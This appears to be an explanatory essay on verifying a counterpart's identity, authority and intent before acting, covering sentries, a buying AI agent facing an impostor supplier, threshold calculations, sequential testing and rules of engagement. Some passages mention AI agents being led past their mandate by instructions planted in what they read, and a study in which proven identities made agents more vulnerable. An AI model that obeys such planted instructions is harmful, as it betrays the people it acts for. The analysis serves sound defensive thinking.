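# Verifying a Counterpart's Identity Before Acting When Checking Is Costly or Dangerous

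## What it means to verify a counterpart, and what it costs

Verifying a counterpart means finding out, before acting towards another party, who it is, what it is allowed to ask for, or what it is going to do. The need arises for soldiers at a gate, bank clerks on the telephone and, more recently, programs that pay invoices unsupervised. Checking takes time or money. In some settings it also endangers whoever is checking, so "always check first" is not obviously the right rule.

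For a sentry at night, checking who is approaching can be dangerous. In the dark, a returning patrol sounds the same as an enemy scout. If the sentry calls out, a friend will answer, but an enemy will learn where he is. Dawkins (1916) pointed out in *Night Operations for Infantry*, a handbook for British company officers, that regulations required sentries to challenge at night, while good sense told them to avoid any noise that might reveal their position. He recommended using a prearranged signal. The sentry gives the signal, the patrol replies, and one man comes forward alone to be recognised. The sentry speaks only if no reply comes, and then no louder than necessary.

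A century later, the US Army teaches a similar drill in *Guard Duty* (2017), its training circular for guards. The guard keeps out of sight if possible, calls "Halt!" when the stranger is about 30 steps away, and lets only one member of a group come close. If commanders have issued a countersign (a secret challenge word and a password to answer it), the guard then says the challenge in a hushed tone and waits for the password. This reveals half of the secret to somebody who may be an enemy. The stranger also takes a risk by answering, because an enemy may have taken over the post, so he withholds the password if he does not recognise the challenge.

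The sentry is a verifier, an agent that must decide whether to check before it acts. The person in the dark is the counterpart. A check is any step the verifier takes to establish the counterpart's identity, authority or intent. An impostor is a counterpart that is not who it claims to be.

### Identity, authority and intent

The question "Who is there?" covers identity, authority and intent. Identity is which particular party (Sergeant Smith) or which kind of party (someone on our side) the counterpart is. Authority is what the counterpart has the right to ask for or agree to, and on whose behalf. Intent is what the counterpart will do if the verifier goes ahead.

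A guard at an ammunition dump may know Sergeant Smith by sight but not know whether he is allowed in tonight. *Guard Duty* requires guards to be satisfied of both identity and authority, beyond a reasonable doubt, before they let anyone pass. Under the chapter *Countersigns and Parole Words* in an older US Army guard manual, guards detain even someone who gives the correct password if they still have a reasonable doubt about that person's authority to pass.

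A guard can also check a person's authority without learning who they are. A commander may issue a parole word, an additional secret for people entitled to inspect the guards. An inspecting officer who prefers not to announce himself answers the challenge with "Friend", walks up and murmurs the word. The guard then has good reason to think the person is entitled to inspect him. He would have the same reason to believe this, mistakenly, of an enemy who had overheard the word and used it.

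Intent is the hardest of these to verify. A sergeant with a valid pass may be planning to steal rifles. The problem is worse with AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on somebody's behalf), because the counterpart can change between the check and the action. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) surveyed the ways such agents prove who they are and found that all of them test something the agent carries, such as a token or certificate, rather than the agent itself. An agent with a valid credential (a signed statement about it that others can check without asking the issuer each time) can exceed its mandate a moment later. An attacker may have planted instructions in something it read, or a new version of the model may behave differently from the old one.

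Good intent proves little else about a counterpart. A junior clerk may sincerely promise a discount without having the authority to grant it.

Standard computer security terms cover only part of what it means to verify a counterpart. The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines authentication as proof that someone possesses and controls an authenticator, such as a password or key, tied to an account. It defines authorizing as deciding to grant access. Neither definition covers what the person will do after gaining access. The guidelines are also meant for people logging in to online services, and NIST notes that they do not explicitly address authentication between machines, so applying these terms to AI agents stretches them.

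Proof of identity leaves authority and intent open, and there is some evidence that it can also do harm. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) measured how far a displayed identity sways AI agents, using one model in three harnesses (the software through which a model reads files and runs commands). Hiding the identities made the agents less vulnerable on 20 of 24 comparisons. Proving the identities genuine raised one of the measures, terminal harm, in every harness. The paper's explanation is that a proven name is more credible. The agents apparently treated proof of identity as if it settled whether to go along. People can make the same mistake when they let someone through a door because of a uniform, but one model is a narrow base for a general claim.

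### Two ways for a check to go wrong

A false acceptance happens when a check passes an impostor. A false rejection happens when a check fails a genuine counterpart.

False acceptance, the error most people worry about first, can harm people other than the verifier. NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management* gives the example of an attacker who gets into an online service that controls a power plant. People who live near the plant suffer even though they never had an account. A verifier that counts only its own losses will underestimate the harm from this error.

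False rejection can be just as final. In a fictional interactive story by the Canadian War Museum, a soldier runs for his own trench without giving the password, and a nervous sentry takes him for a German raider and shoots him. The soldier did fail the check, but he died because the sentry treated a failed check as proof of an enemy. A guard who followed *Guard Duty* would have detained him and called the commander of the relief. That guard would also have wrongly rejected the soldier, but would only have held him briefly, provided he had halted when told to. Armies also try to prevent fatal mistakes with rules of positive identification, which require reasonable certainty that a target is legitimate before anyone attacks it.

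Treating every stranger as hostile doesn't solve the problem. Dawkins remarked that sentries continually fire at nothing at the start of a campaign, which tires and annoys the troops on outpost duty. He admired a French rule in Algeria that required a sentry who fired at night to produce a corpse, or at least bloodstains, or answer for a false alarm.

Making a check stricter stops more impostors but also turns away more legitimate people. A guard who insists on a perfectly pronounced password will stop more enemy scouts, but also more tired soldiers from the guard's own side. Whoever writes the rule can set a limit on one error rate and accept the other rate that results. NIST did this for fingerprints, faces and other biometrics when it tightened the permitted rate of false matches from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Biometric Update attributed the change partly to better technology, which can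 lower both error rates at once.

A verifier can accept an impostor even when its test works correctly. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of a trading bot that claims to be a better-regarded rival while presenting its own valid identifier and signing with its own key. The signature is valid, so a verifier that checked only the signature would accept the claim. The verifier catches the impostor only if it also looks up whose identifier it tested.

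### What a check costs

NIST asks organisations to assess both the harm that an identity system might prevent and the harm that the system itself introduces, for instance to privacy or ease of use. People tend to skip the second assessment. A check can require a fee or computation, take time, expose the verifier, and offend an honest counterpart or make it suspicious.

The direct expense of checking is the easiest cost to see. A company register charges for a search, an employee spends ten minutes on the telephone, and an AI agent uses computing time to read records. *Deception, Identity, and Security*, an article on the game theory of false identities, models the choice between trusting a sender and challenging it for more proof. The receiver incurs the cost of a challenge before it knows whether the sender is honest. If the sender was honest, the model counts the challenge as an unnecessary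 cost. That is fair in hindsight, but whether the challenge was sensible depends on what the receiver could estimate beforehand.

Delay does more harm in some situations than in others. When several parties reach a guard post at once, the guard halts them all and checks them one at a time, which is tolerable in garrison but much less so for a patrol with the enemy behind it. In software, the check often comes too late to matter. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* also reports a trial in which agents had to verify before they changed anything in their workspace. The check finished before the operation in 91.1, 88.8 or 75.6 percent of tasks, depending on the harness.

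Checking a stranger's identity exposes a sentry to danger, and it is hard to choose a safe distance for doing it. Dawkins wanted sentries to let people come fairly near before challenging them, because a near stranger is easier to recognise and can hear a low voice. He can also attack more easily, and the American guard's 30 steps are meant to leave time to react. Businesses also expose themselves when they check. A firm that asks around about whether a supplier is sound reveals to the trade that it is about to buy, and anyone who asks a question shows the other side something about what they do not yet know.

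Offence is harder to quantify. An honest counterpart who has to stop and show papers loses time, and may also conclude that the verifier takes him for a crook. The game-theory article models the burden of being checked, and shows that suspicious receivers can challenge an honest sender so often that it runs out of means to prove itself and starts to look like a bad one. Checks probably offend much less when everyone faces them than when a guard stops only people who look suspicious to him. On a US Army post, even the commanding officer waits for the guard to advance him, and he is unlikely to take it personally.

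The verifier pays the fee for a check and bears the exposure, both sides lose time, and the honest counterpart is insulted. A verifier that considers only its own losses will therefore underestimate the check's total burden.

### A buying agent and a supplier it cannot see

The sentry is a good example of danger but a poor one for commerce, so we will also use a second case. A company uses an AI agent to buy parts. The agent receives a message that appears to come from a supplier's agent. The message confirms an order and gives the account to pay. The buying agent cannot see the sender. It can pay, check, or decline.

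If the company pays and the message is genuine, the parts arrive on time, but if the message came from an impostor, the money is gone. Declining keeps the money safe, but the company may lose a sound deal and annoy a supplier it needs. The company could check by looking up the account, asking the supplier through a channel it already trusts, or demanding a signed proof, but each of these takes time, and the offer may lapse in the meantime.

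The earlier distinctions between identity, authority and intent all apply here. Identity is whether the sender is the supplier's agent. Authority is whether the agent may name a new bank account, or agree to this price, on the supplier's behalf. Intent is whether the supplier will ship the parts once it has the money, and even knowing for certain who the sender is does nothing to settle that.

Unlike the sentry, the buying agent can't be rushed from 30 steps away, but it has no face or accent to go by. Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone can copy a software agent, or the key it uses, without leaving a mark that distinguishes the copy from the original. They also cite a finding that 45.6 percent of organisations run their agents on shared keys. A buyer who tests a shared key may learn which firm it belongs to but not which of the firm's agents is writing, or whether that agent deals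 with payments. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that act across company boundaries, therefore includes among its foundational controls a link, checkable by any counterparty, from every agent to a principal (the person or organisation it acts for). Without that link, an investigator may trace a bad payment to an agent that belongs to nobody in the deal.

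A supplier's agent may pass an identity check and still be unfit to do business, because a fixed credential cannot show whether the agent is working properly now. *AgentDID* (2026), an identity scheme for AI agents, therefore follows the identity check with a small trial task, which adds another fee and delay for the buyer.

### One decision, or a rule for everyone

We can ask what this buying agent should do with this message, or what rule all buying agents should follow. The two questions can have different answers, so we can't just answer the first and apply it to every agent.

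One buyer's decision to check has almost no effect on the number of impostors. If nearly all other buyers check, fraud is seldom profitable, few impostors try it, and this buyer can usually skip the check without being cheated. A rule for all buyers cannot rely on other buyers to check, because it covers everyone. If the rule is to skip the check, impostors will find out and exploit it. *Deception, Identity, and Security* simulated a population of 800 network nodes that could change strategy from one round to the next. It found a stable state in which every node identified itself honestly, and the state held because other nodes could detect and punish any node that turned to deception. The modellers chose the payoffs, so the result shows that checking can keep impostors rare but gives little evidence of how rare they are in any actual market.

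A rule-maker may also want fewer checks than individual buyers do. Each buyer sees only the small nuisance of its own challenge, but an honest supplier with a thousand customers faces a thousand challenges. A rule-maker who adds these up may prefer that somebody check the supplier once and let the others rely on the result. A population can arrange that, or build a common register that makes every check easier, while a lone buyer can't change how burdensome checking is.

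The sentry is in the same position. He bears most of the danger of calling out, and the men asleep behind him get most of the benefit. If an army let each sentry decide whether to challenge, sentries would probably challenge less often than the army needs.

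## Working out whether a check is worth its cost

The buying agent can pay, check or decline, and the best choice depends on four quantities. p is the chance that the message came from an impostor, given everything the agent knows before it checks. G is the company's gain from dealing with a genuine supplier, L is its loss if it pays an impostor, and c is the cost of a check. G and L are relative to declining, which counts as zero. If declining would annoy a supplier the company needs, that belongs in G. c includes delay and any danger to the verifier, though the danger is much harder to express in money.

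### When the check makes no mistakes

An agent that pays without checking gains G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so on average it gets (1 − p)G − pL. An agent that checks first pays only genuine suppliers, so on average it gets (1 − p)G − c.

Checking and paying unchecked bring the same gains from genuine suppliers, so checking is better when the loss it prevents is more than its cost, that is, when pL > c. Checking beats declining when (1 − p)G > c. The agent should therefore pay unchecked when p is below c/L, decline unchecked when p is above 1 − c/G, and check in between.

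Suppose a genuine order is worth $20 to the company, an impostor would take $1,000, a check costs $2, and the probability p of an impostor is 1%. The lower threshold is 2/1,000, or 0.2%, and the upper one is 1 − 2/20, or 90%. Since 1% is between the two, the agent should check. Paying unchecked is worth 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 1,000 = $9.80 on average, and checking is worth 0.99 × 20 − 2 = $17.80.

The value of information is how much a check improves the expected result before its cost is subtracted. Here it is $10, the expected loss that the check removes. It is highest when paying and declining would have the same expected result without the check, at p = G/(G + L), or about 2%. At that point a perfect check is worth $19.60. If the check costs more than that, the agent should never buy it, and should pay when p is below 2% and decline when p is above.

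Doctors face the same choice. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two threshold probabilities of disease. Testing is worthwhile only between them. Below the lower one the doctor withholds treatment, and above the upper one the doctor treats without testing. For the buying agent, the disease corresponds to an impostor and the treatment to refusing to pay. According to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, fever alone justifies treating a child where malaria is common and no test exists, because malaria can kill and the drugs are fairly cheap. Once a test is available, the single treatment threshold splits into two, with testing worthwhile between them.

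These calculations weigh every dollar equally, which is reasonable for a company that can absorb a $1,000 loss. A company that the loss would ruin should consider more than the average outcome. For such cases, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes two other ways to value information, by the increase in expected utility it brings and by the most the decision-maker should pay for it.

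### When the check can be wrong

Suppose a check catches a share d of impostors and wrongly rejects a share f of genuine suppliers. Compared with paying unchecked, it saves p·d·L by stopping impostors and loses (1 − p)·f·G by turning away genuine suppliers. The check is worth running when p·d·L exceeds c + (1 − p)·f·G.

With d = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the buying agent's check saves $9 on average. It costs $2 plus an average of 99 cents in lost business, so checking leaves the agent $6.01 better off on average than paying unchecked. The agent's expected result is $15.81, compared with $17.80 for the perfect check.

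Errors also change the thresholds. The lower one becomes (c + fG)/(dL + fG), or 0.33%, and the upper one becomes ((1 − f)G − c)/((1 − f)G + (1 − d)L), or 14.3%. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives equivalent formulas for medical tests, counting both the test's price and any harm it does to the patient.

The lower threshold has hardly moved, but the upper one has dropped from 90% to 14%. A check that misses one impostor in ten loses an average of $100 per impostor who tries, while a genuine supplier brings in only $20. Once impostors are common, those losses use up the gains from genuine suppliers.

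| Chance of an impostor | Pay unchecked | Perfect check | Check with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $18.98 | $17.98 | $16.88 |
| 1% | $9.80 | $17.80 | $15.81 |
| 10% | −$82.00 | $16.00 | $5.10 |
| 50% | −$490.00 | $8.00 | −$42.50 |

(Declining is worth $0 in every row.)

This treats d and f as fixed, but many checks return a score, and someone chooses the passing score. The best cut-off depends on p, because a lenient one avoids turning away good suppliers when impostors are rare, while a strict one is better when they are common. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that ignoring this adjustment leads doctors to test too little, because a test is more useful when its cut-off can be adjusted. A company that judges its check only at the default setting may make the same mistake.

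### A check that cannot change the decision

Suppose p, the chance that the supplier is an impostor, is 40%, and the agent runs the error-prone check. The chance rises to 92% if the supplier fails and drops to 6.6% if it passes. Both results are informative, but the agent should pay the supplier only when the chance is below about 2%, so it declines either way and the $2 check is worth nothing.

The same thing happens when p is very low. If p is 0.05%, a failed check raises the chance of an impostor to only 0.9%, so the agent should still pay.

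A check can change the agent's decision only within a range of p, which depends on how strongly each result shifts the odds. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* derives the doctor's two thresholds this way, from the treatment threshold and the accuracy of the test. A fail is 18 times as likely from an impostor as from a genuine supplier (0.9/0.05), so it can switch the agent from paying to declining only if p was above 0.11%. A pass is 9.5 times as likely from a genuine supplier, so it can switch the agent from declining to paying only if p was below 16%. Outside that range, even a free check would be useless. The $2 price narrows the range to between 0.33% and 14.3%.

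In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms gives a general proof, which he credits to the statistician I. J. Good, that free information can't lower the expected outcome of a decision. Someone who acts without checking must choose one act whatever the check would have shown. If they check first, they can choose the best act for each result, and they can still ignore the result and do what they would have done anyway. Checking raises the expected outcome only if at least one possible result would lead them to act differently.

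Skyrms also states the proof's assumptions. One is that checking doesn't alter the thing being checked. He recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. Another assumption is that the decider will act sensibly on the result. If the company's software pays every invoice on its due date whatever the check shows, the company gains nothing by buying the check. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, gave seven AI models the choice of buying checks and found that AI models also buy useless ones.

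### Acts that cannot be undone

The loss L is larger when an act can't be undone. If the company pays by a method that lets it recover 90% of a fraudulent payment, L falls from $1,000 to $100, and the lower threshold for a perfect check rises from 0.2% to 2%. At p = 1%, the agent then does better on average by paying at once ($18.80) than by checking first ($17.80). This holds only if someone notices the fraud in time to recover the money.

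A sentry about to fire risks shooting a friend, which cannot be undone, so L is enormous and c/L is close to zero. He should check even when he is nearly sure the target is an enemy, unless the check is itself very dangerous or could not stop him from firing.

The probability of fraud often rises with the stakes, so multiplying their averages understates the expected loss. Suppose half of all messages put $100 at risk and have a 0.1% chance of being fraudulent, and the other half put $1,900 at risk with a 1.9% chance. The averages are $1,000 and 1%, which suggests an expected loss of $10 a message. The true figure is $18.10, nearly all of it from the large payments. *The threshold model revisited* covers the medical version of this problem, in which the probability of disease and the value of the outcomes are not independent. A buyer can avoid most of the error by calculating the expected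 loss separately for large and small payments.

Waiting can also be irreversible, because another buyer may take the parts. Bai (2022), in *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, models two firms that can each pay for information before taking a step they can't reverse, where whoever takes the risky step first has an advantage. A firm on its own gathers information when it is moderately unsure and acts when it is nearly certain. With a rival, every delay adds a risk of coming second. For fairly optimistic firms, Bai finds an equilibrium in which both decide immediately without gathering information, even when it is free. A buying agent competing for scarce parts should therefore include the chance of losing them in c.

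### Evidence that arrives piece by piece

So far the agent has made one check and received one answer, but often it can use each reply to decide whether to ask another question. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a rule for this in the 1940s. In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, Wald (1945) wrote that the investigator decides beforehand what risks of a wrong choice to accept, then keeps accumulating cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose.

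The rule uses a likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence would be from an impostor divided by how probable it would be from a genuine supplier. The ratio starts at 1, and after each reply the agent multiplies it by the ratio for that reply. The agent rejects the supplier if the result reaches an upper bound, accepts if it falls to a lower bound, and otherwise asks again.

Wald's usual upper bound is (1 − β)/α and his usual lower bound is β/(1 − α), where α is the acceptable rate of false rejection and β is the acceptable rate of false acceptance (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024, *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*).

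Suppose the buying agent asks about details of past orders. A genuine supplier's agent gets 90% of these right, and an impostor gets 30% right. A right answer multiplies the ratio by 0.3/0.9, or one third. A wrong answer multiplies it by 0.7/0.1, or 7. The company tolerates 5% false rejections and 1% false acceptances, so the bounds are 19.8 and 0.0105. One run might go like this:

| Question | Answer | Likelihood ratio | Agent's next step |
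|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.333 | ask again |
| 2 | right | 0.111 | ask again |
| 3 | wrong | 0.778 | ask again |
| 4 | right | 0.259 | ask again |
| 5 | right | 0.086 | ask again |
| 6 | right | 0.029 | ask again |
| 7 | right | 0.0096 | accept |

Without the slip at question 3, the agent would have accepted after five answers. If the first two answers had been wrong, the ratio would have reached 49 and the agent would have rejected the supplier at once.

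*Optimal curtailed designs for single arm phase II clinical trials* (2019) gives a standard formula for yes-or-no observations, which puts the average at 5.3 questions for a genuine supplier and 2.8 for an impostor. The formula assumes that the ratio lands exactly on a bound, but it usually goes past, as when it falls to 0.0096 and the bound is 0.0105. Working through all the possible runs gives averages of about 6.3 and 3.9.

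The same overshoot makes Wald's bounds approximate. Fischer and Ramdas note that the bounds keep the sum of the two error rates within α + β, but one rate can exceed its own limit. Bounds of 1/α and β guarantee both limits. Here they would be 20 and 0.01, which would have changed nothing in this run.

With exact bounds, no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. In *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) measured the saving over a test that fixes the number of observations in advance, in an idealised case where evidence arrives continuously. When both errors have the same limit, the saving is between 36% and 75%, with 51% at a limit of 5% and 58% at 1%. When the limits are unequal, the saving can shrink almost to nothing, which matters to verifiers because they usually fear one error much more than the other.

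Computer networks already use the method to tell hostile counterparts from harmless ones. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) applies it to portscans, in which an attacker tries many addresses in search of a vulnerable machine. Harmless computers and scanners differ in how often their connections to new addresses succeed, so each attempt is evidence. In practice, four or five attempts were enough to identify a scanner. The verifier gets this evidence by observing the attempts, without having to ask anything.

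Wald's bounds depend only on error rates, not on p. An agent that has an estimate of p can often stop sooner. If p is 1% and each question costs 40 cents, three right answers reduce the chance of an impostor to 0.037%. The expected loss is then 37 cents, which is less than the price of another question, so the agent should stop, although Wald's rule would require at least two more questions.

The method also assumes that each answer is independent evidence. *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026) points out that a test with two fixed bounds is generally no longer the best one when observations are not independent. An agent that wrongly assumes independence can also accept an impostor on weak evidence. Suppose one impostor in 20 has stolen the supplier's whole mailbox and can answer every question about past orders. Five right answers should bring the ratio down to only about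 0.09, but an agent that treats them as independent will calculate 0.004 and accept. More questions about past orders won't help, so the agent needs a different kind of evidence, such as a call to a number it already had on file.

### Where p comes from

All of these calculations need a value for p, and the buying agent usually doesn't have one. Doctors can at least count cases of appendicitis, which doesn't become more likely when a hospital cuts back on scans, but impostors may well become more common when a company cuts back on checks.

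The agent doesn't need an exact value of p. With the error-prone check, it should check at any p between 0.33% and 14.3%, so it can check even if it can't tell whether p is 1% or 10%. A needless check wastes at most about $3, counting the genuine suppliers it turns away, while skipping a needed check costs $6 on average if p is 1% and $87 if p is 10%. When p seems to be near the lower threshold, it is therefore better to err towards checking.

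A range that includes the threshold is harder to act on. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that, under the plausible existing decision rules, Good's result about free information does not hold for people whose probabilities are imprecise. An agent that can only place p between 0.1% and 5% may not be able to assume that even a free check is worth having.

**Base rates.** The company can estimate p from the share of past messages that turned out to be fraudulent, but the estimate depends on which messages it counts. If 10 out of 10,000 were fraudulent, p is 0.1% and the agent should pay without checking. But suppose 500 of those messages named a new bank account, and 9 of the 10 frauds were among them. Then p is 1.8% for a message that names a new account, and the agent should check. For the rest, p is about 0.01%. All of these estimates leave out frauds that nobody noticed.

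A company may also have received too few messages to estimate p well. If p were 1%, it would still have about a 5% chance of receiving 300 messages without a single fraud. To rule out a p of 0.33% with the same confidence, it would need about 900 messages without fraud.

A cautious company might assume the worst case, that the counterpart is an impostor. Taken literally, this sets p at 100%, and the agent declines everything and never checks, because a check could only confirm what it has already assumed. If the true p is 1%, the company gives up $15.81 on every message. A milder version uses the highest p that the record allows, such as 1% after 300 clean messages. This is sensible when L is very large or the record is short, but it still tends to produce too many checks, which also burden honest suppliers.

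The agent can also imagine everyone who would plausibly send these exact words in this situation, and choose one response for the whole group. If 10 in 1,000 such senders are impostors, paying them all earns $9,800 and checking them all earns $15,810. Choosing for the whole group stops the agent from being reassured by details that an impostor would copy. A correct logo and a polite tone are about equally likely from genuine senders and impostors, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1 and they should barely change p.

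The weakness of this method is that the agent has to invent the group of possible senders. Nobody has counted the impostors in it, and a small change in how the agent describes the message can change who belongs. The method can also be unfair to an honest supplier that has changed banks, because the agent treats it according to what suits the group as a whole.

None of the three ways of estimating p works well against an adversary who knows the rule. If the company checks only invoices above $500, impostors will send invoices for $499, and last year's base rate for small invoices will be out of date. The worst-case estimate doesn't change, but only because it was never based on the evidence. Imagining the group helps if the agent includes people who would send this message because they know how the agent will respond, but it then has to guess how many there are. How far p rises depends on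 what impostors stand to gain and risk, so p is partly the outcome of a game between them and the verifiers.

A company can at least watch for such changes by checking a few routine messages at random, including ones it would pay unchecked under the formula. Checking one message in 20 costs at most about 15 cents a message and gives the company a running estimate of p in a group it would otherwise never test. But the company would need about 900 clean checks, or 18,000 messages at that rate, to be fairly confident that p is below 0.33%. A small buyer will never see that many messages, and may do better to check every payment it could not recover.

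## Writing a rule that requires identification before force

A soldier who sees a car speeding towards his roadblock has no time to estimate p, L and c. Somebody has to weigh them in advance and give him the result as a rule he can remember. Armed forces do this with rules of engagement, which specify when and against whom troops may use force. Armies have rewritten these rules many times after troops shot the wrong people or failed to shoot legitimate targets.

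A rule that requires soldiers to identify a person before using force must specify what triggers the requirement, how sure they must be, and when they may skip it. It also needs a default for people they can't identify. The rule also determines, often implicitly, who bears the danger while a soldier waits.

### What the American rules require

The base text for US forces is the Standing Rules of Engagement, which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in June 2005. The Department of Defense (2023) released a redacted copy under freedom of information law. Commanders add rules for each mission.

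The 2005 rules may no longer apply. A revision was due in 2014, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016). But *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in the US Army's 2020 handbook for military lawyers, still gave the 2005 text as current, and the department released the same text in August 2023. The Pentagon may have issued a new edition since, and much of it would probably be secret.

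The duty to identify is clearest for aircraft. US forces must identify any unknown object in or approaching airspace they are defending, by any means available. They can look at it, call it on the radio, compare its track with filed flight plans or interrogate it electronically. If none of that works, a fighter goes up to look when feasible, and its pilot must avoid startling the people in the other aircraft. The aircraft's location therefore triggers the duty, whether or not anybody finds the aircraft suspicious.

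The Standing Rules also list innocent explanations to consider before firing at an aircraft in self-defence. The aircraft may be lost or in distress, hijackers may control it, or the pilot may be trying to defect.

The standard of proof usually comes from the mission's rules. The card that American ground troops carried into Iraq in 2003 required positive identification before they fired. A soldier who couldn't reach reasonable certainty had to ask the next higher commander.

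The card gave no number for "reasonable certainty". If we apply the same reasoning we used for the buying agent's threshold, the certainty a soldier needs should depend on how bad each mistake would be. But the card used the same phrase for a single rifle shot and for a bomb on a house, so the soldier had to adjust the required certainty himself. Separate rules limit the expected harm to bystanders.

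### Status and conduct

American troops can arrive at a lawful decision to fire either through the target's status or through its conduct.

The status route begins when a senior authority declares a force hostile, whether it is an army, a militia, a terrorist group or even a civilian force. Troops may then attack its members on sight, without waiting for a threatening act, unless they are surrendering or too wounded or sick to fight. A soldier has to establish that the person belongs to the declared force, but doesn't need a name. A uniform is normally enough. The decision to fire depends on getting this identification right, because the target may be asleep or eating lunch.

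Troops responding to a person's conduct do not need to identify his status. They may respond to a hostile act, which is an attack or other use of force against US forces or people and property they are protecting. They may also respond to hostile intent, which the Standing Rules define as the threat of imminent use of force. Both definitions extend to force that impedes the mission. A soldier can fire back without finding out whether the gunman is an insurgent, a bandit or a farmer who has mistaken the patrol for thieves.

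So soldiers have to verify identity under the status route and intent under the conduct route. Intent is harder to verify, and they usually have to judge it in the few seconds when they are most frightened.

Under the Standing Rules, the person on the spot uses all the facts known at the time to decide whether a threat is imminent. Imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", and the rules set no outer limit in minutes or hours. They call for a warning and a chance to withdraw only when time and circumstances permit.

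A unit commander has a right and an obligation to defend the unit, which no superior's rule can remove. But the commander can order individual soldiers to hold their fire when they would otherwise be free to defend themselves. This shifts some of the risk from strangers to the commander's own soldiers.

### Three defaults for an unknown aircraft

Air defence crews often have an unidentified blip on their screens. Many armed forces handle this with weapons control states, standing orders that a commander can change as the situation changes.

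| Weapons control state | When crews may fire | What happens to an unknown aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Only in self-defence or on a formal order | Crews leave it alone |
| Tight | At aircraft they have positively identified as hostile | Crews leave it alone and keep trying to identify it |
| Free | At any aircraft they have not positively identified as friendly | Crews may shoot it down |

Hold and tight both bar crews from firing on an unidentified aircraft. A crew can act on its own identification under tight, but under hold it can fire only if ordered to or attacked, even when it is certain of the identification. Self-defence is allowed in all three states.

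Moving from tight to free shifts the burden of proof from the crew, who had to establish that an aircraft was hostile, to the aircraft, which must now establish that it is friendly, perhaps by answering an electronic friend-or-foe signal. An airliner or a damaged friendly plane may be unable to do so. Free makes sense when a commander has already kept friends and civilians out of an area, so that p is very high for anything that appears there, but it is a terrible default for airspace with scheduled flights.

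The crew's skill at identifying aircraft is separate from its default response to unidentified ones. A commander who learns that enemy bombers are coming can change the default in a minute without retraining anybody.

### What the law adds

Military rules must comply with the law of armed conflict. Its main treaty text on checking targets is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object. Under Article 50, if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one.

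The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to deny that customary law, which binds states regardless of the treaties they have joined, contained any presumption of civilian status. The Pentagon revised the passage in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This brings the American position much closer to the Protocol, but the new wording does not specify how strong the information must be, so a thin intelligence report could be enough.

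Lawyers also dispute what "feasible" means when a check would endanger the attacker's own troops. Britain and several other states take it to mean practicable given all the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. When it ratified the Protocol, Britain added that the presumption of civilian status applies only where substantial doubt remains and does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. Under the American manual, commanders may count added risk to their own forces as a reason to judge a precaution not feasible.

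Critics accept that danger to troops matters, but they object to treating any increase in danger as decisive, because nearly every check on a battlefield adds some. A patrol that waits another minute to see whether a man is carrying a rifle or a shovel is in more danger than one that fires at once, so on the broadest reading the duty to verify would almost never apply.

The critics seem to me to have the better of this as a matter of drafting.

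Danger to the verifier belongs in c, the cost of the check, so that a rule-writer can compare it with the harm of a mistaken attack. Letting any danger rule out the check amounts to setting c at infinity. The treaty leaves open the moral question of how much danger soldiers are obliged to accept for the sake of strangers.

### When the exception does most of the work

A rule that requires identification except in self-defence works as intended only if self-defence is the exception, and in Afghanistan it often wasn't. Insurgents dressed like everyone else, so troops could seldom establish whether someone was a fighter and relied on conduct instead. In *When Looks Could Kill*, Gaston (2017) drew on more than 75 interviews to compare how American, British, French and German forces applied self-defence there. Most of the international soldiers who fired did so after an ambush or a bomb, or when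 they faced a suspected suicide bomber, typically on the authority of self-defence or hostile intent.

Ordinary behaviour could look like a threat. Troops killed civilians who came too close to convoys, ran away during night raids or dug irrigation ditches. In one case Gaston describes, American soldiers in Helmand shot a man crossing a river with a yellow jerry can, because insurgents made bombs from such cans. He had no weapon or bomb-making materials. According to a journalist on the patrol, the soldiers then asked permission to shoot whoever came for the body, and their superiors refused.

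At checkpoints, soldiers used escalating warnings to test a driver's intent. They would shout, dazzle the driver with a light, show their weapons, take a last look and only then shoot. *Rules of Engagement* describes this as a way to assess a threat, since a driver's response to signs, barriers and warning shots gives clues to what he intends. An Army lawyer told the Harvard clinic's researchers that if a car keeps speeding, soldiers conclude that the driver has seen the warning shot, knows the rules and is breaking them on purpose.

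That inference fails when the driver has not noticed the warning. Soldiers told the researchers about drivers with bad brakes, loud radios or no glasses, and about one who was rushing a pregnant woman to hospital. Suppose that one car in 1,000 carries a bomber, that bombers ignore the warnings 95% of the time, and that 2% of innocent drivers miss or misread them. If soldiers fired at every car that kept coming, only about 4.5% of those cars would carry a bomber. If better signs and barriers cut the innocent failures to 0.1%, that share would rise to about 49%. These invented figures show why the layout of a checkpoint can matter more than the soldiers' judgement. Ignoring a moving convoy's warnings is weaker evidence of an attack, because the soldiers can't lay out the road ahead of them.

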